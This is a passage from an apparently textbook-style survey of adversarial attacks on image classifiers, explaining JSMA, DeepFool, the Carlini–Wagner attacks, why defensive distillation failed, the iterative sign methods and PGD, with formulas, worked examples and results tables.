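Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack searched for the smallest perturbation but was slow, and in 2015 and 2016 three groups published alternatives. The saliency-map attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. DeepFool finds a short ℓ2 perturbation in a few steps. Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped the earlier attacks. Their attack takes much longer than DeepFool but finds smaller perturbations.

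### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack for the ℓ0 norm, so it changes a few pixels by a large amount. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For a 28 by 28 digit and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries.

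The attack uses the Jacobian to score pairs of pixels. For pixels p and q, target class t and logits z, the two scores are:

α_pq = ∂z_t/∂x_p + ∂z_t/∂x_q

β_pq = Σ_{j≠t} (∂z_j/∂x_p + ∂z_j/∂x_q)

Here α is a score and has nothing to do with the step size of other attacks. It estimates how fast the target logit rises as both pixels get brighter, and β estimates the combined change in all the other logits. The attack then works as follows:

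1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Among the pixels not yet changed, keep only the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and choose the pair with the largest −αβ.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the label t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Papernot and colleagues scored pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, brightening one pixel raises the target logit at a rate of 5 but also raises the other logits at a rate of 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the other logits at a rate of 6 but lowers the target logit at a rate of 0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with α = 4.5, β = −5.9 and a score of 26.55.

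They tested JSMA on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, by trying to turn each of 30,000 digits into all nine wrong classes. With a limit of 112 changed pixels, 97.10% of the 270,000 attacks succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 people online to identify digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. The researchers concluded that humans could not perceive the changes, but they had tested whether people could still read the digits, not whether they noticed the changes.

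JSMA requires a great deal of computation on larger images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 299 by 299 colour photograph has about 36 billion pairs of values. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added an untargeted version and another that gives the attacker more flexibility.

### DeepFool

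Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact solution. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and the shortest route to it is perpendicular:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If w = (3, 4) and the score is 5, then ‖w‖₂² = 25, so δ = (−0.6, −0.8), with an ℓ2 length of 1. A sign step changes both values by ε and lowers the score by 7ε, so ε must be 5/7, or about 0.714, to bring the score to zero. This gives the sign step an ℓ2 length of 1.01. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the sign step is smaller, because its largest change is 0.714 instead of 0.8. The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool takes exactly this sign step in the linear case.

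A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if the input is a single number x = 2 and the score is x² − 1, which has a boundary at x = 1, the first three steps land at 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The steps get closer to the boundary but never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02, which in this example moves the input to 0.98, on the other side of the boundary.

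With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the original class y. The loop is:

1. For every wrong class k, compute the difference in scores, f_k − f_y, and the difference in gradients, v_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y.
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |f_k − f_y| / ‖v_k‖₂, and choose the class with the smallest distance.
3. Move by |f_k − f_y| · v_k / ‖v_k‖₂² for that class.
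4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to the first step with the new image.

The nearest class may not have the second-highest score. A class that trails by 2, with a gradient difference of length 4, is at an estimated distance of 0.5, while a class that trails by only 1, with a gradient difference of length 1, is at an estimated distance of 1. Computing a gradient for every class is slow when there are 1,000, so the attack library documented in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) has a setting for the number of classes to test. According to the report, DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen class.

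DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with FGSM and L-BFGS by dividing the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image and averaging the results:

| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
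| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | no figure |

FGSM's perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 25 times as large on ImageNet. L-BFGS produced perturbations slightly larger than DeepFool's and took at least 36 times as long. The comparison with FGSM exaggerates the difference, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one value of ε for each network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, so many images were perturbed more than necessary. FGSM also isn't designed for the ℓ2 norm. When they compared it with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

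Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the networks for five more epochs, or passes through the data, on adversarial examples. DeepFool examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust. FGSM examples made some networks less robust and raised LeNet's ordinary test error from 1% to 4.4%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were so large that some changed the digit itself. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also made them less useful for training, which supported this explanation.

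DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. At each step, it moves the image to the boundary it estimates is nearest, without checking whether a different route would be shorter.

### The Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' approach of minimising a weighted sum of distance and loss, but changed almost every part of it. Their attack solves:

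minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

In place of cross-entropy, f measures how far the target logit trails the largest other logit:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, f is 2. The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how confident the attacker wants the classifier to be in the wrong label. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target logit equals the largest of the others, and the optimiser can then lower the objective only by shrinking δ. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target logit leads by 5, when the classifier assigns the target at least e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of any other class. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 except when they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool other models.

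The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 5 shows what c does. Let f be the score, which is the amount by which the target trails, and let d be the distance moved straight towards the boundary. Up to the boundary at d = 1, the objective is d² + c(5 − 5d), which has its minimum at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the attack stops halfway to the boundary. With c = 0.4 it just reaches the boundary, and any larger c gives the same answer because f is zero beyond it. In a real network, a large c can lead the optimiser to a more distant adversarial example, because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest and the distance term has little influence on them.

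The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. It runs the whole minimisation at one value, then tries a lower value if the attack succeeded or a higher one if it failed, halving the interval between failure and success each time. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

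### Keeping pixels in range

Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, most optimisers used for neural networks cannot enforce the box constraint themselves. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to add it. The first, projected gradient descent, clips the image after every step. This can disrupt optimisers with momentum, which base each step partly on previous ones, because their stored state doesn't account for the clipping. The second, clipped gradient descent, puts the clip inside f instead. A pixel can then drift far above 1, where the derivative of f with respect to that pixel is zero, so the gradient cannot bring it back.

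A change of variables avoids both problems. The attack optimises a new variable w_i for each pixel value, unrelated to the weights w above, and sets:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w_i. The drawback is that the pixel's derivative with respect to w_i shrinks near the ends of the range. For a pixel value v, the derivative is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 at v = 0.99. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i, so Carlini and Wagner scaled the tanh by slightly more than ½.

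The minimisation uses Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable using running averages of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations but took much longer. Because all three can get stuck in a local minimum, Carlini and Wagner suggested running the attack from several random starting points near the original image.

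### Comparing seven objectives

Before settling on this f, they tried seven candidates with each of the three ways to enforce the box constraint. They used 1,000 random instances, with 20 values of c for each instance and 10,000 iterations of Adam for each value. That is 200,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one target class, or 1.8 million for all nine wrong digits, whereas FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image. Adam usually got within 5% of its best result after 1,000 iterations, so a tenth of the work would have been enough for most images.

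These are the MNIST results for a random target class with the tanh change of variables. Here p is the vector of softmax probabilities, (u)⁺ means max(u, 0), and softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth version of (u)⁺.

| Objective | Success rate | Mean distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂: (max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t)⁺ | 44% | 3.22 |
| f₃: f₂ with softplus | 44% | 3.47 |
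| f₄: (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅: a logarithm of p_t | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆: (max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t)⁺ | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇: f₆ with softplus | 100% | 3.53 |

The low figure for f₂ is misleading because it covers only the 44% of attacks that succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, f₆ did best, and adding κ to it gives the final attack. The method of handling the box constraint mattered less than the choice of objective. With f₆, projected gradient descent averaged 3.41, slightly better than the change of variables at 3.47, and clipped gradient descent averaged 4.11. Carlini and Wagner label these figures as ℓ2 distortions, but they may be squared lengths, because the final attack averages 1.76 on MNIST random targets, and 1.76² is about 3.1, which is close to the figures here.

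Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives and attribute this to the size of its gradient. When the gradient of f is tiny at the original image, c must be very large for the attack to change the image. The gradient then grows rapidly as the image approaches the target class, so with the same c the optimiser takes overly large steps and the distance term has little effect. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For f₄, the average c was about a million.

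This explanation fits f₄, which depends directly on the target's probability. When a classifier is confident in the correct label, the target's probability is near zero, and a small change to the image barely alters it. But the explanation does not fit the usual cross-entropy, −log p_t. The derivative of that loss with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when p_t is near zero, so the gradient with respect to that logit is large from the start. The results do not support the ranking either. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with a distortion about 25% higher than that of f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on roughly half the instances. Cross-entropy was the worst only among the objectives that always succeeded, and the reason for its larger perturbations remains unclear.

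Two of the printed formulas also contain errors. The paper gives f₁ as −loss + 1, but minimising that would push the image away from the target class, so the formula should be loss − 1. It gives f₅ as −log(2p_t − 2), the logarithm of a number that is never positive. One possible correction is log(2 − 2p_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. Near the original image, the gradient of this version would be as tiny as that of f₄, yet attacks using f₅ never failed. Carlini and Wagner may therefore have run a different formula.

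### Rounding to whole pixel values

The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, so rounding them to save an 8-bit file can undo the attack, as it would have undone the panda attack. Rounding rarely affects FGSM with ε = 0.1, which moves pixels by 25.5 levels, and it doesn't change the extreme pixel values that JSMA sets. Carlini and Wagner's changes are far smaller, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier. If that were spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values, each would change by about 0.16 of a grey level, and rounding would erase the perturbation.

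They therefore rounded every result to the nearest level and checked the label again. If rounding had undone the attack, they changed one pixel value at a time by whole levels until it worked again, and this repair never failed. All their reported success rates are for the rounded images.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 version repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that change contributed. It then restores the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value and excludes it from later runs. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails with the pixels that remain. Choosing which pixel to restore by the size of its change alone led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. JSMA, by contrast, starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

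The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the norm penalises only the first. The optimiser reduces that one, lets the other grow past it, and can keep swapping between them. The ℓ∞ version instead penalises every change above a cap u:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i (|δ_i| − u)⁺

The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, which is needed to penalise large negative changes. The cap starts at 1, and the attack multiplies it by 0.9 each time it finds an adversarial example with every change below the cap. Reaching 0.013, the average for a random target on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. Both versions start from a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds. They also save much time by starting each run from the previous solution.

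### Results against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. For a random target class, the average distortions were:

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA using logits | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA using probabilities | 45 | 110 | could not run |
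| ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

All the other attacks that ran succeeded every time. Iterative FGSM, which takes many small sign steps, produced distortions close to those of the new ℓ∞ attack. In one case, the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, its distortion was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones.

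DeepFool is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their ℓ2 attack on the easiest wrong class. DeepFool's average ℓ2 perturbation was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 for their attack. The CIFAR-10 classifier was only 80% accurate, and an image that it already mislabels needs no change, which lowers the average for the easiest class. On ImageNet they used only correctly classified images, and DeepFool's average was still almost three times as large, at 0.91 compared with 0.32.

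They also claimed that the ℓ∞ attack could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Changing that bit moves a value by 1/255, or about 0.004. Untargeted attacks needed a change of that size on average, but attacks with a random target needed 0.006, and those targeting the least likely class needed 0.01, or about 2.5 pixel levels. The claim may hold for some photographs, but not for the average one.

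The improved ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to copy the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using two networks of the same size. Their method relies on a softmax with a temperature τ:

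p_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
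3. Train a second network on the same images at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to discourage overconfidence and make the network's output change more smoothly from one image to the next. They tested this with JSMA, running 900 targeted attacks on each network with at most 112 changes per image.

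| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients. With training at temperature 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother, more robust classifier. They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already designed to be close to optimal against any model. They acknowledged that L-BFGS or FGSM might still defeat it.

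In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that defensive distillation also reduced FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the tiny gradients had a simpler cause. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on a distilled one.

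Suppose an ordinary network has logits of 5 and 0 for two classes, which gives the second class a probability of about 0.007. A distilled network might have logits of 500 and 0, which give it a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the second probability as exactly 0 and the first as exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny for any very confident correct answer, but here it becomes exactly zero, so L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM have no direction to follow.

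The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used to test distillation failed for the same reason. It used derivatives of the probabilities, although they had introduced the attack with derivatives of the logits. The logit version also failed, because it counts a change in any logit equally, even for a class with almost no chance of becoming the label. If brightening a pixel raises the target logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15, the attack may reject the pixel, although the second change has practically no effect on the probabilities. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger.

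Carlini and Wagner first repaired JSMA with two small changes. They divided the logits by the training temperature before the softmax, which restored usable gradients, and selected single pixels by α − β, computed from the probabilities. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average, but they had tuned it for distilled networks.

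### How the new attacks reached 100%

The attacks in Carlini and Wagner's longer paper needed no repair. Their f compares logits directly, so its gradient never passes through the softmax, and the search over c adjusts to the larger logits. All three attacks succeeded on every image against networks distilled at temperature 100. The average distortions for a random target class were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
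|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. Their MNIST results support this. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relationship between temperature and the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). On CIFAR-10, however, fooling the distilled network took a perturbation nearly twice as large in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. That is still very little protection, since an ℓ2 length of 0.60 is equivalent to changing every value by less than three grey levels.

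They also defeated the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a high κ, so that it misclassified the images with high confidence, then gave those images to the distilled network. At κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them too.

Dividing the logits by the temperature made L-BFGS and JSMA work against defensive distillation, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that attacks much simpler than theirs, including a targeted gradient-sign method, can also get past the defense.

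Akhtar and Mian report that Papernot and colleagues later revised the defence to address its numerical problems, and they class the defence as gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a new defence to find out why existing attacks fail against it and whether a small change would make them work.

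## Repeated gradient steps within a fixed budget, 2016 to 2017

FGSM follows one gradient for the whole distance ε, although the gradient can change considerably along the way. An attacker can account for this change by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient before each one, as iterative FGSM did in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. The two standard forms of this approach are the basic iterative method, which researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI introduced in 2016, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which a group at MIT used in 2017 to measure robustness and to train more robust networks.

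### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, start from the original image and repeat a small sign step, clipping the result each time:

x_0 = x

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)))

The clip enforces both the ℓ∞ budget and the box constraint. Its limits depend on the original image x, so the total change never exceeds ε, no matter how many steps the attack takes.

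Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level, or 1/255. For a budget of k/255, they took min(k + 4, 1.25k) steps, which gives 5 steps for k = 4, 10 for k = 8 and 20 for k = 16. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the edge of the budget in k steps, so the rule allows a few extra steps while limiting computation.

They also repeated the targeted step towards the least likely class. This iterative least-likely-class method targets y_LL, the class with the lowest probability on the original image, at every step.

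x_{t+1} = clip(x_t − α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y_LL)))

They tested both methods and FGSM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a deep convolutional network. Under FGSM, accuracy stayed roughly level up to a perturbation size of 32/255, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the photographs either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did below about 48/255, and then stopped improving.

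*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports results for an Inception v3 network with 78.3% accuracy on unaltered images. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy to 31.4% with a budget of 2/255 and 25.9% with a budget of 16/255. The least-likely-class method reduced it to 23.3% and 0.7% at the same budgets. Aiming at one unlikely class was therefore more effective than raising the loss of the correct class, even when any wrong label counted as a success.

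### Printed and photographed images

These attacks assume that the attacker can give the classifier exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples would still work if the classifier's input came from a camera. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. They printed pairs of original and altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a mobile phone. They took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance, so that the conditions would vary. A program then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and crop out the images.

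For each attack and budget, they used 102 randomly chosen images. They also ran a test with 102 images prefiltered to favour the attacker, where the classifier labelled every original correctly and mislabelled every altered version with at least 80% confidence. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly after they are photographed.

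| Attack | Images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | Prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | Prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | Prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

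Photographing the printed images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On the random images at 16/255, the network's accuracy under the least-likely-class method rose from 1.0% before printing to 60.0% afterwards. Under the basic iterative method it rose from 28.4% to 49.0%, and under FGSM it barely changed, from 36.3% to 36.4%. Each destruction rate for random images is based on only about 35 to 80 successful attacks, so a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is much too large to be due to chance.

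Kurakin and colleagues argue that iterative attacks produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full ε, whereas an iterative attack can adjust each value in small steps, and the result may depend on a precise combination of values. This would also explain why prefiltering helped FGSM but made the iterative attacks less durable. High confidence in a wrong label may have required a combination too delicate to survive being photographed.

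A separate test on 1,000 images supports this account. Changing the brightness or contrast, which leaves fine patterns largely intact, destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine patterns, destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples.

### Projected gradient descent

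Mądry and colleagues used the attack as the inner part of robust training, which they wrote as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, no permitted perturbation can change its predicted label. But a weak attack underestimates this maximum, so training against one may lower the estimate without lowering the true worst-case loss.

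To estimate the maximum, Mądry and colleagues used PGD:

x_0 = x + u, where each u_i is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection onto the permitted set, which under an ℓ∞ budget is the same clip as before. The attack is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Plain projected gradient descent would step along the gradient itself, but Mądry and colleagues used the gradient's sign because this makes the step size easier to choose.

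Two details are easy to get wrong in code. The gradient must be computed at the current image x_t, although Mądry and colleagues' printed formula has x. If it were computed at x, every step would repeat the FGSM direction. The projection must be centred on the original image x. The formula in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) centres it on x_t, which would let the perturbation grow by α at every step without limit.

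PGD uses the same update as the basic iterative method but starts from a random point within the budget. The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so running it again gives the same result. Each PGD run can take a different path and reach a different maximum. With several restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails. If a single run has a 10% chance of fooling the network on some image, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of fooling it at least once.

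### Two pixels, four steps

Suppose two pixel values start at 0.50 and 0.98, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. The first may range from 0.469 to 0.531. The budget would let the second range from 0.949 to 1.011, but the box constraint caps it at 1. Suppose also that the random start adds 3/255 to the first value and 1/255 to the second. The gradient is positive for both values until step 4, when it turns negative for the first.

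| Step | First value, before clip | After clip | Second value, before clip | After clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5118 | 0.5118 | 0.9839 | 0.9839 |
| 1 | 0.5196 | 0.5196 | 0.9918 | 0.9918 |
| 2 | 0.5275 | 0.5275 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| 3 | 0.5353 | 0.5314 | 1.0075 | 1.0000 |
| 4 | 0.5235 | 0.5235 | 1.0078 | 1.0000 |

At step 3, the budget limits the first value and the valid range limits the second. At step 4, the first value moves back from its limit because the gradient at the new image has a different sign. FGSM cannot make this correction. The second value stays at 1, only 5.1/255 above its starting value, because the valid range prevents it from rising through the rest of its budget.

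### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

One step with α = ε from the original image is FGSM. With smaller steps, a pixel needs at least ε/α steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget. After a random start it may need up to 2ε/α, because it can begin at the opposite edge. Each change in the gradient's sign adds more steps. The product αT, the farthest a pixel could travel without clipping, should therefore be well above ε.

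Later work often sets α as a fraction of ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) does this for the basic iterative method, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) does it for PGD.

| Setting | ε | α | T | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
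| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| Dong, white-box attacks | varied | 0.15ε | 20 | 3 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.25ε | 20 | 5 |

The MNIST ratio of 1.33 is enough for the attack to cross the allowed range of most pixels, even from a random start, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The box constraint limits a black pixel to values between 0 and 0.3, a range the attack can cross in 30 steps.

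If the steps are too small, PGD can be weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this in classifiers of network traffic, where PGD with α = 0.01 did less damage than FGSM. PGD became steadily stronger as α grew, and overtook FGSM at about α = 0.05. The same would happen with images, because ten steps of 0.01 change a value by at most 0.1, even if the budget is 0.3, although the paper considers the effect peculiar to standardised tabular data. The paper recommends α = ε/T, the smallest step size that can use the whole budget in T steps. With steps of that size, a pixel whose gradient changes sign even once will not reach the edge of the budget.

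If the step size α is 2ε or more, any pixel with a non-zero gradient jumps to one end of its range at every step, so the attack cannot settle on a value in between. Goldstein, Ni and colleagues (2019) found that iterative sign attacks without restarts were highly sensitive to the step size. They proposed drawing it at random, and reported better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a later attack, Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.

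To check whether T is large enough, one can record the loss at every step and see whether it has levelled off. In Durgule's experiments on a small network for pictures of clothing, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. But adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves. A flat curve shows that more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help, but a different attack might still do better.

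Restarts usually affect a model's measured accuracy more than they affect comparisons between models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised PGD's success rates but did not change which type of network was more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders by their response to 10-step PGD and found nearly the same order with one restart as with five (rank correlation above 0.97).

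### 100,000 restarts per image

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, and a gradient attack might stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

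The runs found different maxima, about as far apart as random points within the budget and at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The budget therefore contains many different perturbations that are about equally harmful.

Some of the adversarial perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss. Linearity around the original image therefore cannot explain every adversarial example, although it may explain why FGSM often works.

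On this evidence, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist all such "first-order" attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

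The 100,000 runs show that PGD gives consistent results, but they don't rule out a better gradient attack, because they all used the same update rule and cross-entropy loss and covered only ten images. Mądry and colleagues also tried PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which was slightly less effective than cross-entropy against their adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, accuracy after 40 steps was 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% for cross-entropy after 20. This supports the conjecture, but only for one alternative loss.

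### Training on FGSM images

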